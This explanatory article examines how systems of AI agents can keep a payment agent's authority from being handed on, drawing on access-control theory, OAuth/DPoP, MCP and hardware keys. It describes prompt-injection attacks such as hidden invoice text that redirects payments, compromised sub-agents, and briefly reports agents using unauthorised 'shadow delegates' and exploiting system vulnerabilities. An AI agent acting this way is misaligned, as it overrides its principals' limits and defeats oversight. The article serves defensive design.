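# Non-delegable authority in systems of AI agents: can the power to act be made impossible to hand on?

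## What does it mean for an AI agent to hand on the power to act?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works towards a goal in steps and takes actions along the way, such as paying an invoice, sending a message, deploying code or opening a valve. Actuation means any such act that changes something outside the agent. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Delegation is any step by which one component gives another some of its power to act, and a power is non-delegable if its holder can use it but cannot pass it on, whether by choice, by mistake or under attack. Companies have long had rules like this for people, such as requiring the finance director to sign in person. It is much less clear that software can keep to such a rule when the holder is a language model and someone is trying to move the power elsewhere.

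### How an agent acts

A language model by itself produces only text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the software that turns this text into actions. A harness runs the agent in a loop. The model plans a step, the harness translates the model's output into an action, and the outcome comes back as new input. A scaffold supplies the tools and services that the model may use.

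To make a payment, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and gives its arguments, such as an account number and an amount. The harness sends the call to the bank with a credential, typically a secret string that the bank accepts as proof that the request comes from an authorized customer. The bank's payment system is the actuator, the part that moves the money. The model doesn't need to see the credential, and other software can inspect, change or refuse the request before the transfer happens.

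An agent can also start other agents. Commonly, an orchestrator splits a task among worker agents, each a separate running instance with its own context. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, coding tools already worked this way, but the team had not yet seen organisations deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. Agents can also become connected without anyone planning it. For example, a company may design a conversation for a human at a supplier. If the supplier uses an agent instead, the system then includes an agent that the company does not govern.

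Suppose a company allows only its payments agent to release bank transfers, up to €50,000 a day. An invoice-reading sub-agent opens the PDFs that arrive by email and passes the payee, account number, amount and due date to the payments agent. The sub-agent has no access to the bank. The payments agent also exchanges messages with a supplier's agent, mostly about late payments and changed details. The company is the principal, and the payments agent is the holder, the component that the company gave the permission to. The company wants the power to release money to stay with the payments agent.

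### Permission and authority

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral dissertation on secure software, distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is a direct access right, meaning what the access rules let a component do itself. Authority is the ability to cause an effect, directly or through others that respond. If a company gives its bank credential only to its payments agent, it controls permission, but the company cares about authority.

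In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to a password file and Bob does not. Bob can still change the file if he has permission to talk to Alice and she chooses to write whatever text he asks her to. He then has authority over the file, although he is not on any access list. In the same way, if the payments agent pays whatever the invoice reader reports, the reader can spend €50,000 a day.

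Suppose the company wants to verify that the reader can never release a transfer. Looking up the current permissions is trivial and gives the wrong answer. So does a perfect forecast of every permission the reader will ever hold. Miller marks all analyses based on permissions alone as "unsafe" for this reason: none of them can reveal indirect access. What the company needs is the reader's eventual authority, $EA$, and that is intractable, since it depends on what all the programs involved will do. The way out is to compute something larger that is sure to contain it. Miller gives two candidates:

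$$EA \subseteq BA \subseteq TA$$

$TA$ is the bound given by the map of permissions alone, assuming every component does the worst the map allows. $BA$ also accounts for how some components actually behave. If "the reader releases a transfer" is absent from either set, it is also absent from $EA$, so the company can trust that result.

$TA$ is easy to work out but nearly useless here. The reader may send messages to the payments agent, and the payments agent may pay, so $TA$ shows only that the reader might be able to cause a payment. That remains true as long as the two can communicate. $BA$ is the useful bound, but it requires reliable knowledge of how the payments agent behaves. An engineer can get that knowledge for a small conventional program by reading the code. Nobody has sufficiently reliable knowledge of how a language model behaves when it reads free text from strangers, which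 is a good reason to put ordinary code between the model and the bank.

*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions for Miller's informal ones. Miller's original analysis deliberately excludes covert channels, such as signals hidden in the timing of requests, so even a correct bound covers only the overt routes.

### The confused deputy

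Alice may know that she is acting for Bob, but a confused deputy is tricked into using its permission for a party who lacks it. The name comes from an incident that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, where users ran a compiler that could write debugging output to a file of their choice. The compiler also had permission to write to files in a system directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information.

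According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which to use for each write. Checking file names would not have solved this, because some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one in it. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and permits its use. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler holds a separate one for the statistics file. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot give the compiler one.

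Hardy's compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, but a language model gets instructions and data as one stream of text. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the UK National Cyber Security Centre's view that a model only predicts the next token, that attacks on this weakness may never be wholly preventable, and that security teams should think of such a system as an "inherently confusable deputy". Unlike the compiler, the payments agent has to spend the company's money based on documents that outsiders wrote, so it cannot simply refuse to use its own authority for an outsider's benefit.

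### Seven ways the authority could move

The payments agent's authority could reach another component by seven routes, and "non-delegable" means something different for each.

1. A copied credential. The secret string leaks from the harness or its logs, and whoever has it can pay. Miller points out that access to plain data is a matter of knowledge and not of permission: anyone who can work out the right number has it, and a private key is a number. Non-delegable here means that the secret cannot leave the holder, or is worthless anywhere else.

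2. A sub-grant. A grant is the record or token that gives a holder its permission, and a sub-grant is one derived from it. The payments agent might issue the invoice reader a token good for €5,000 a day. The usual safeguard is attenuation, the rule that a sub-grant may be narrower than its parent and never wider. That limits how much moves. Non-delegable is stricter: no valid sub-grant can exist at all.

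3. A relayed command. The invoice reader sends "pay €12,000 to this account today" and the payments agent does it. No credential or token has moved, and the bank's records look perfect. Bob reached the password file this way. Non-delegable becomes a condition on behaviour: the holder does not use its permission merely because another component told it to.

4. A ready-made order. The supplier's agent writes out the complete instruction, with payee, amount and reference already in the bank's format, and the payments agent attaches its credential and forwards it, perhaps unread. The holder contributes nothing except its standing with the bank. Non-delegable means that the order must be the holder's own composition. David McFadzean's claim that design can make actuation non-delegable involves a gate, a trusted component in front of the actuator, which rebuilds each order from its content and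 authorises its own version.

5. A duplicated holder. An operator restores the payments agent from a backup while the original is still running, or the agent starts a second instance of itself. If each copy keeps its own running total, the daily limit is now €100,000. If the bank keeps the total, the limit survives, but two components decide where the company wanted one. Non-delegable means at most one live holder at any moment.

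6. Deference. Before each transfer the payments agent asks the supplier's agent whether the payment is in order, and it always follows the answer. The supplier's agent commands nothing and the payments agent writes every order itself, yet the decision lies with the supplier. Reid and colleagues list a related weakness, conformity bias: models trained to be agreeable go along with an apparent consensus instead of checking for themselves. Non-delegable means that the holder really decides, which is a claim about causes and hard to verify from outside.

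7. Assembly from permitted pieces. Suppose the invoice reader may correct supplier records, a purchasing agent may raise orders, and the payments agent releases any transfer for which record, order and invoice agree. The reader and the purchasing agent can then send money to an account of their choosing, and the rules allow every step. Bucci, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes a near relative, in which one delegate combines several delegations to exceed what any of them intended, and blames the lack of any layer that evaluates their aggregate. Non-delegable is then a property of the whole group, and no check on a single agent can establish it.

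A defence against one route may not block another. If the company locks the credential in hardware so that no copy can leave, the relayed command still works. Anyone who claims to have made authority non-delegable should therefore say which routes they have blocked.

### Who is trying to move it

Anyone who claims that authority cannot be handed on must also say which adversary the claim covers. The weakest is an outsider who can only plant text that an agent will read, such as a line of white text on an invoice with an instruction to substitute another account number. This attack is called prompt injection. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* treats the worst case, for a model that calls tools, as equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to those tools. It advises concentrating on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, and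 not just on keeping malicious text away from the model.

A compromised sub-agent is more dangerous, because an attacker who fully controls the invoice reader can send anything that the channel to the payments agent will carry, in the right format and at a plausible moment, and can try again when something fails. The payments agent is also likely to trust the message, since Reid and colleagues note that agents tend to assume the principal has approved requests from upstream.

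In the strongest case, a payments agent's outputs steer towards handing its authority on. The cause may be a flaw in training, an outsider's persuasion, or just that the work goes faster with three helpers who can all pay. In the mild form, an authorised agent brings in what Bucci calls a shadow delegate, a tool or sub-process used without the principal's permission. Bucci adds that language-model agents have gone beyond their authorisation by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in the systems around them.

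The ranking follows from Miller's bounds, because a behavioural bound is only as good as the components whose behaviour the analyst relies on. Against the outsider, the company can at least assume that nobody has replaced either agent. Once the reader is compromised, the company can rely only on the payments agent, and against a willing holder it can rely on neither. In that last case, the company has to assume that Alice will choose to write what Bob asks, which is the only one of the three conditions that a designer might have hoped to break by training her better. Any remaining security has to come from parts that the model cannot influence.

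### Why keep authority in one place, and why not

One reason for a principal to stop an agent from handing on its authority is accountability. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, because dismissal and liability, which deter people, don't deter an agent with a transient identity. Organisations also separate duties so that no single actor can both initiate and approve a consequential act, and this safeguard fails if the approver's power can pass to the initiator. Keeping the power with a single agent also helps contain failures, because the company knows what to switch off and how much damage that agent can do. Finally, some acts can't be undone. Money that has reached a fraudster's account is often gone for good, and a later audit can only establish how it got there.

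Most work is nonetheless done through delegation, and an orchestrator that could hand nothing on would have to do every sub-task itself. Bucci counts a total ban on redelegation as a failure in its own right, because delegates who cannot pass on a small part of their authority end up sharing credentials instead. This is a strong objection to banning all delegation. It is weaker against a rule that lets any number of sub-agents read, match and draft but forbids handing on the power to make the final release, though the pressure to share credentials would return if the sole holder of that power became a bottleneck.

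### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

For over fifty years, security engineers have worked on parts of computer systems that an untrusted program cannot influence. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel that advised the US Air Force on how users with different clearances could share one computer when some of them might be malicious and could write their own programs. The panel started from the idea of a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised types of reference.

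The mechanism that performs the check must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, or its decisions cannot be trusted. It must always be invoked, and any program that is allowed to skip it becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that it works in every case. Anderson compared GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, with these requirements. GCOS III suspended its memory checks for much of the time it was working on a user's behalf, and with its supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

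In the payments company, the gate in front of the bank would have to fill this role. "Always invoked" means that there is no other way to reach the bank, such as a saved password for its website. "Tamper-proof" means that the payments agent cannot edit the limit or the gate's code. "Small" might mean a few hundred lines of code that compare the payee, amount and running total with fixed rules. A language model could not be the gate under these requirements, because nobody can test one completely.

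No known team of hired attackers had yet failed to break into a system, and the Anderson panel thought that even a failed attempt would leave the system's security unknown. The same caution applies to any defence for AI agents that is supported mainly by a list of attacks it survived.

The gate also depends on other parts of the system. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything the policy depends on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry, *trusted computing base (TCB)*, defines it as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. For the payments company, this includes the gate's code, the operating system and machine it runs on, the store that holds the credential, and the counter for the daily total. A fault in any of these can undo the policy, but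 a fault in the payments agent should not. Anderson's concept also assumes correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware.

A reference monitor of Anderson's kind compares requests with permissions, so it can stop the invoice reader from calling the bank. But when the payments agent uses a valid credential to request a €12,000 transfer, the request looks the same whether the agent matched an invoice to an order or followed an instruction hidden in a PDF.

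## Can a permission be made impossible to copy or give away?

If the company wants only its payments agent to release money, the reference monitor's list of authorised accesses must continue to give that permission to that agent alone. Whether it does depends on how the system records permissions and who can change the records.

### Access lists and capabilities

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented all the permissions in a system as one table, the access matrix. It has a row for every subject, meaning an active component such as an agent, and a column for every object that a subject might use. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Part of the payments company's matrix might look like this:

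| | Bank account | Supplier records |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | own | own |
| Payments agent | pay | read |
| Invoice reader | none | read |

An access list corresponds to one column. The bank keeps the list with the account and looks up each requester in it. A capability list corresponds to one row, so the payments agent keeps its own tokens and presents one with each request.

Access lists and capabilities contain the same facts, but rights spread differently in each. With an access list, someone has to edit the bank's record to give another agent access, and the bank can allow only the account's owner to do that. In the simplest example that Harrison and colleagues give, a file's owner can give any other process the right to read, write or execute the file, but a process that has one of those rights without owning the file can't give any rights to others. Under that rule, the payments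 agent could pay from the account but couldn't add the invoice reader to the list. With capabilities, the agent sends the reader a token, and the bank takes no part in the transfer.

One drawback of using an access list for a non-delegable power is that the bank usually recognises the payments agent by its credential, so the list doesn't protect against a copied credential.

The other drawback is administration. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) describes a firewall in front of a US military network. Its access list would be huge, and the list would need an access list of its own, since nobody in the Army should decide on access for the Navy. The nested lists would reproduce the whole hierarchy of the Defense Department. If people instead carry signed permissions, the firewall needs only one entry, for a key belonging to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary delegates to subordinates,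 who delegate to theirs, until an enlisted man receives permission to use one protocol but not to delegate that permission.

### Can anyone predict where a right will end up?

Once rights can move, the company will want to know whether the invoice reader could ever gain the right to pay. Harrison and colleagues made this question precise. In their model, a system consists of an access matrix and a finite set of commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in the matrix and, if they are, can enter or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. A command leaks a right $r$ if it enters $r$ into a cell that did not contain it. A starting configuration $Q_0$ is unsafe for $r$ if some sequence of commands leads from it to a leak of $r$, and safe otherwise.

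The analyst should first delete from the matrix any subjects the company trusts. The finance manager can always grant the right to pay, so leaving the manager in would make the answer trivially "unsafe".

Sometimes the answer is easy to find. Suppose that only an owner can grant rights and nobody can grant ownership. With the manager gone, no remaining subject owns the bank account or can become its owner, so the right to pay from it cannot spread. The configuration becomes unsafe if the company adds a command that lets an agent give any of its rights to a helper it has created, because the payments agent can then create a helper and give it the right to pay.

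Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system. The proof uses the Turing machine, an abstract computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of states. It was already known that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will eventually reach its final state. The proof then shows how to build a protection system that imitates any given machine:

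1. Each subject represents a cell of the tape, and subject $s_i$ owns subject $s_{i+1}$, which puts the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another right, which only the subject under the head has.
3. For each possible move, a command deletes the old symbol and state, enters the new symbol, and enters the new state at the neighbouring subject. If the head moves past the last cell used so far, a command creates a new subject.

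At most one command applies at any moment, so the matrix reproduces the machine's steps exactly. The right that represents the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide every safety question could therefore also decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

This rules out a general checker that accepts any set of rules, but a particular system can still be proved safe, as Harrison and colleagues caution. Safety remains undecidable even when deletions are forbidden and rights can only accumulate, according to the lecture slides in Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects makes the question decidable, but the problem is then complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially. For AI agents,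 starting a sub-agent is a create command. If a company keeps its set of agents fixed, an algorithm can decide whether the system is safe, though perhaps not in a reasonable time.

Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for systems in which every command makes just one change, but considered such systems too restricted to be interesting. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the 1976 proof of how hard that restricted problem is and gave a corrected one.

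### Take-grant: a set of rules with a quick answer

A designer can also give up generality and choose rules that are easy to analyse. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented such a system in the same year, 1976, and that the time needed to decide its safety grows only linearly with its size. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out four rules. The permissions form a graph, in which an arrow from $x$ to $y$ carries the rights that $x$ has over $y$. Two of the possible rights are special, "take" and "grant":

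- Take: if $x$ has the take right over $y$, then $x$ can acquire any right that $y$ has.
- Grant: if $x$ has the grant right over $y$, then $x$ can give $y$ any right that $x$ has.
- Create: $x$ can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- Remove: $x$ can delete rights that it has over another node.

Only subjects can apply the rules, but passive objects, such as folders, can have rights stored in them.

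Snyder illustrates the rules with a small graph that carries over directly to the payments company. It starts with three nodes, the invoice reader, the payments agent and the bank. The reader has the grant right over the payments agent, so it can give the agent things but cannot take anything from it. The payments agent has the right to pay at the bank. The reader then obtains that right in four steps:

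1. The reader creates a folder, the fourth node, and has both take and grant rights over it.
2. The reader grants the payments agent the grant right over the folder.
3. The payments agent grants the folder the right to pay.
4. The reader takes the right to pay from the folder.

A right has flowed out from the payments agent through an arrow that seemed to let rights flow only towards it. The direction of a take or grant arrow between two subjects makes no difference to where rights can eventually go, which is why the test for safety is quick. Instead of trying sequences of steps, an algorithm finds the nodes that already have the right and checks whether a path of take and grant arrows connects them to the node in question. Any such path is enough if every node is a subject, but if the path runs through passive objects, only certain patterns of arrows will do. The search takes time proportional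 to the number of nodes plus the number of arrows. If the company removes the arrow between the reader and the payments agent, no path remains, and the reader can never acquire the right, however many nodes either of them creates later.

The test assumes that everybody cooperates, and in this example the payments agent must carry out step 3. Snyder therefore also defines theft, in which a subject acquires a right without any of its original owners granting it. To steal the right to pay, the reader would need a way to get the take right over a node that has it. Here nobody has the take right over the payments agent, so theft is impossible. The payments agent loses exclusive possession only if it carries out step 3, either willingly or because someone has tricked it, and trickery is a real risk for an agent that reads email from strangers.

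### The "may delegate" flag

Under the take-grant rules, anyone with a right can grant it onwards wherever an arrow allows. Many real systems can instead mark a grant as final. The group behind SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), a certificate format from the 1990s, debated how far that marking should go. An SPKI certificate is a signed statement that the owner of a certain key has a certain permission. The owner of a key signs with its private half, which they keep secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public half.

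Ellison recounts that the group split into three camps. One wanted no control over delegation, because a keyholder who is forbidden to delegate can still lend out the private key or set up a proxy that signs requests for the intended recipient. A prohibition would therefore be ineffective, and it might make things worse by encouraging people to share keys.

Another camp wanted a yes/no flag to control whether a permission could be delegated. Its example was the US Commerce Department, which might authorise manufacturers to declare their own cryptographic software exportable. The department would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it would not let any of them pass the authorisation on.

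The remaining camp wanted a counter that limited how many levels deep a delegation could go. The group abandoned this original design because nobody could predict the right number. Someone might always need one more level, such as for a temporary laptop key. Limiting depth also does little to limit how widely a permission spreads, since a keyholder at any level can delegate to as many others as it likes.

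The group chose the yes/no flag. The holder may delegate the permission, or any part of it, if the flag is set to yes, and otherwise may only use it. The group decided against a restriction that would let someone delegate a permission but not use it, because that person could create a second key and delegate the permission to that key.

The flag prevents sub-grants as long as whoever checks the certificates enforces it. If the payments agent signs a certificate for the invoice reader anyway, the bank sees that the agent had no permission to delegate and rejects it. But the flag does not address the objection from the camp that wanted no control. Ellison concedes the logic of that objection but assumes that either users will value their private keys too much to lend them or the keys will be locked in hardware that prevents copying. Neither stops a user from setting up a service that signs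 on request, though Ellison thought a lack of network connectivity might. That was a fair hope in 1999, but an AI agent that pays invoices is online whenever it works.

### Tokens that work only for their holder

Most credentials on the web are bearer tokens, strings that work for anyone who presents them, so ordinary communication can transfer rights. In take-grant terms, read access to the payments agent's logs amounts to a take right, and any channel on which the agent can send text amounts to a grant right. The payments agent and the invoice reader exchange text, so by the quick test the reader can get the right to pay. To change that result, the designer needs a token that can't be used by someone who has only its text.

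Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify one way to do this for OAuth, the most widely used system for issuing access tokens to applications. The issuer ties each token to a public key, and every request must include fresh evidence that the sender has the private key. For the payments agent, a transfer would go like this:

1. The harness creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected storage.
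2. The harness asks the authorisation server, which issues tokens, for an access token. It attaches a DPoP proof, a short statement signed with the private key.
3. The authorisation server returns a token tied to the public key, for example by including a hash (a short fingerprint) of that key.
4. To make a transfer, the harness writes a new proof. It contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. If the bank has supplied a nonce, an unpredictable value of the bank's choosing, the proof contains that too.
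5. The bank checks the signature, and checks that the key which signed the proof is the one tied to the token. It also checks that the address, type of request, token hash and any nonce match, and that the proof is recent. If it keeps a record of identifiers, it rejects any that it has seen before.
6. If all the checks succeed and the token is otherwise valid, the bank handles the request.

What a thief can do depends on what the thief has obtained:

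| The thief has | What the thief can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Nothing at a bank that enforces the tie to the key, but a bank that only understands bearer tokens would probably accept it | Enforcement at every server that accepts the token |
| The token and one proof | Send a request to the same address, possibly with different contents | Expiry within seconds or minutes, and rejection of repeated identifiers |
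| Brief control of the harness | Sign proofs dated in the future and use them later from another machine | Nonces from the bank, or short-lived tokens |
| Lasting control of the harness, but no copy of the key | Get any request signed while the harness is online | Nothing in DPoP |
| The private key | Sign any request from anywhere | Replacement of the key |

The second row matters to anyone who moves money this way, because a DPoP proof covers the address and type of request but not the body, which is where the payee and amount would normally be. A thief who intercepts an unused proof for "send a payment instruction to this address" could attach it to their own instruction. Fett and colleagues left the body out deliberately to keep DPoP simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to protect it. They allow designers to add other signed information, and a company that uses DPoP for payments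 should include a hash of the instruction. Mutual TLS, covered by a separate standard (RFC 8705), ties a token to the certificate that the client uses to set up its encrypted connection. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that methods like this can give stronger protection for message integrity and against replay, but they designed DPoP for situations where such methods are impractical, such as applications that run in a browser.

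Legitimate users may also misuse proofs. Fett and colleagues imagine a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and copies them to another machine for later use, bypassing the bank's audit controls. A payments agent could likewise prepare proofs in advance and give them to the invoice reader. Nonces prevent this because nobody can sign a value that the bank hasn't yet issued, so the payments agent would have to sign each request live.

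A willing payments agent could also try to get the reader its own token. DPoP ties a token to whichever key signed the proof in step 2, and it doesn't authenticate the client. If the payments agent used its own login to submit a proof that the reader had signed with the reader's key, the authorisation server might issue a token that works for the reader. To prevent this, the server should accept only a key that the company has registered for the payments agent in advance. Fett and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which malicious code inside the client gets new tokens tied to the attacker's key.

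### The ban on passing tokens along

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language-model applications to outside services. Each service sits behind an MCP server, which may have to call other services. The server can do this most easily by forwarding the token it received.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server to pass on a token that it received from a client, and requires it to reject any token that was not issued specifically for it. If the server needs to call another service, it must get a separate token from that service's own authorisation server. The current revision of the protocol's specification is dated 28 July 2026, according to the project's blog.

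The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes several risks of forwarding a token. A forwarded token can bypass limits and monitoring that depend on who is supposed to use it. The service that receives it may log the wrong identity, which hampers later investigation. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one can get into the others.

The ban restrains only honest servers, since a malicious one can still forward tokens. Protection against malicious servers comes from the other half of the rule, which requires every service to check that a token was meant for it. Fett and colleagues report that restricting tokens to a particular service proved too cumbersome for many deployments, and they recommend tying tokens to keys as a stronger defence. With DPoP, a malicious tool server that received a token and proof could not use them at the bank,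 because the proof contains the tool server's address.

To guard against theft, the July 2026 revision requires secure storage and recommends short-lived tokens. Both help, but a stolen token can still be used while it is valid. An Internet-Draft published the same month, IETF's *EPOP* (2026), proposes a format for key-bound tokens that would also cover MCP. The ban has also left practical work for developers. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a blog post written before the July revision, criticized the specification for leaving implementers to work out how a server should get a token to act for a user elsewhere, and said that companies were improvising. Such improvisation can easily lead to a shared credential with broad permissions.

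### Making a key too valuable to lend

Ellison assumed that people will value their keys too much to lend them, and a system can be designed to make this more likely. In *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (2001), Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed two deterrents to lending anonymous credentials. An anonymous credential lets its owner prove a fact, such as a paid subscription, without revealing who they are. This makes lending a particular problem, because the service can't tell the owner from a friend. The first deterrent ties the credential to a valuable secret from outside the system, such as the key to the owner's bank account, so that lending the credential means handing over that secret too. The second ties all of a person's credentials together, so that lending one means lending all of them.

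This could work well for people but is a poor fit for AI agents. A payments agent has no savings of its own, so the company would bear the loss if the agent lent out its permission, and the risk of that loss is unlikely to stop a model that is following a hidden instruction in an invoice. An accidental leak would also do more damage, because the thief would get the valuable secret as well. The deterrent applies only to owners who give the secret away, so an owner could still stay online and produce proofs for a friend, one at a time, without revealing it.

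### Keys that never leave the hardware

Ellison's other assumption, that hardware will hold the key, fits software agents better. A hardware security module is a separate device that can generate a private key, store it and sign with it, but has no command for exporting it. An enclave does a similar job inside an ordinary processor by isolating a small program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. If the payments agent's key is kept in either one, the language model and the harness never have it, so they cannot leak it through a log, a message or a prompt injection.

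This protection works only if the hardware has no flaw that reveals the key, and nobody copied the key before it went in or kept a backup somewhere less secure. An enclave must also stay isolated from anyone who controls the rest of the machine. An operator may still be able to clone an enclave or restore it to an earlier state, which can cause trouble without revealing any key. If these conditions hold, nobody can move the payments agent's power by copying its credential, or evade a ban on sub-grants by lending the key.

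But the hardware will sign whatever its authorised software submits. Fett and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run code in the client can make new proofs with a key that can't be exported, for as long as the client is online, and can send requests with those proofs from a different device. A willing payments agent could make proofs for the invoice reader in the same way.

Better hardware of the same kind would not solve this. The bank can send unpredictable challenges that only the key can answer, but it receives only the answers. If the agent forwards each challenge to its hardware and returns the result to the reader, the reader can satisfy the bank as well as the agent can. Preventing that requires controlling which requests reach the key.

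Even so, a key that can't be copied is worth having. A thief who needs the agent's cooperation to make payments loses access as soon as the company shuts the payments agent down, whereas a copied key would keep working until someone replaced it. Every payment also has to pass through one place, where the company can use ordinary code to check the request before the hardware signs it.

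## How do the delegation controls built for AI agents work, and how do they fare in tests?

Locking the payments agent's key in hardware keeps the key from being moved. But most companies also want agents to delegate some of their power in a controlled way, such as by letting a sub-agent settle one small invoice. The usual design is an attenuated chain, a series of grants in which each derives from the one before it and permits nothing that the earlier one didn't. Software that enforces such a chain can also forbid a holder from deriving any further grant, which is the strictest case.

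### Tokens that anyone can narrow

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced macaroons, web tokens that a holder can narrow without asking the issuer. Each macaroon lists caveats, which are conditions that must all hold when someone uses the token. An HMAC protects the list. This function turns a secret key and a message into a short code from which nobody can recover the key.

Suppose the bank has a secret key $K$ and issues a macaroon with the identifier $n$. Each caveat $c_i$ then produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

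$$t_0=\mathrm{HMAC}(K,n),\qquad t_i=\mathrm{HMAC}(t_{i-1},c_i)$$

1. The bank computes $t_0$, adds the caveat $c_1$, "at most €50,000 a day", and computes $t_1$. It gives the payments agent $n$, $c_1$ and $t_1$, but not $K$ or $t_0$.
2. The payments agent adds $c_2$, "only to supplier 417, at most €5,000", and computes $t_2$ with $t_1$ as the key. It sends the invoice reader $n$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $t_2$.
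3. The reader sends all of this to the bank with a payment request. The bank recomputes the codes from $K$, compares the last one with $t_2$, and checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

To remove $c_2$, the reader would need $t_1$, which it can't derive from $t_2$. Hacking Distributed (2014) explains that a caveat is easy to add but impossible to remove. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a blog post from the hosting company Fly.io, includes a routine of fewer than ten lines that checks the whole chain of codes.

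The payments agent didn't need to contact the bank to create the sub-grant. That is convenient for an orchestrator with many workers, but it is what the company wants to prevent for a non-delegable power. A plain macaroon is also a bearer token, so the agent could send the reader its own copy with no new caveat. The bank can prevent both by adding a caveat that requires a fresh signature from the payments agent's key. Nobody can remove that caveat, so every macaroon derived from this one would need the same key.

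### A record of who acted for whom

In OAuth, agents usually get a derived token from the authorisation server. The standard for this, RFC 8693, describes token exchange, in which a component presents a token it has received and asks for a new one to use with the next service. The new token can contain a "subject", the person for whom everyone is acting, and an "act" claim, which names the current actor. Earlier actors appear in further "act" claims nested inside that one. If the finance manager starts an orchestrator and the orchestrator calls the payments agent, the subject is the manager, the current actor is the payments agent, and the nested actor is the orchestrator.

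Recording the delegation chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that token exchange records who acted but has no mechanism for computing a smaller scope at each step. An authorisation server may issue a narrower token, but the standard leaves that to whoever configures the server.

The record is also weak evidence. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that earlier actors "remain informational only" under RFC 8693, so the bank is not expected to refuse a payment because a suspicious agent appears further back in the chain. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a mailing-list write-up, describes how someone with two genuine delegation tokens could combine steps from both into a history that never happened. This is possible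 because the steps are not individually signed. The server's signature on a finished token protects it from later changes, but the bank still has to trust that the server put together a true history.

Several proposals address these gaps. In the June 2026 version of their draft, Prasad and colleagues define six ways to preserve and validate the chain across exchanges. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors in different kinds of token. Both are individual drafts, not adopted standards.

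The most useful part of RFC 8693 for making a power non-delegable is the "may_act" claim, which restricts who may act on someone's behalf. If the manager's token names only the payments agent in that claim, the authorisation server can refuse to issue a derived token to the invoice reader. The claim does roughly what SPKI's yes/no flag does, and both depend on the checker to enforce them.

South, Marro and colleagues made the general case for authenticating delegation in a 2025 position paper, *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) groups that paper with work that binds authority to the user's intent and to the steps of a delegated workflow, or that governs communication between agents. Authentication identifies the person and the agent behind a request, but not what prompted the agent to make it.

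### Where the standards stand

Official guidance is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) is a concept paper for a possible project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. It consists largely of questions, including how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

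The candidate answers are mostly existing standards, including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. Another candidate is Next Generation Access Control, which represents policies as a graph and has built-in support for delegation. The initial project would cover agents inside an enterprise and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it would help the payments company with its invoice reader but not with the supplier's agent.

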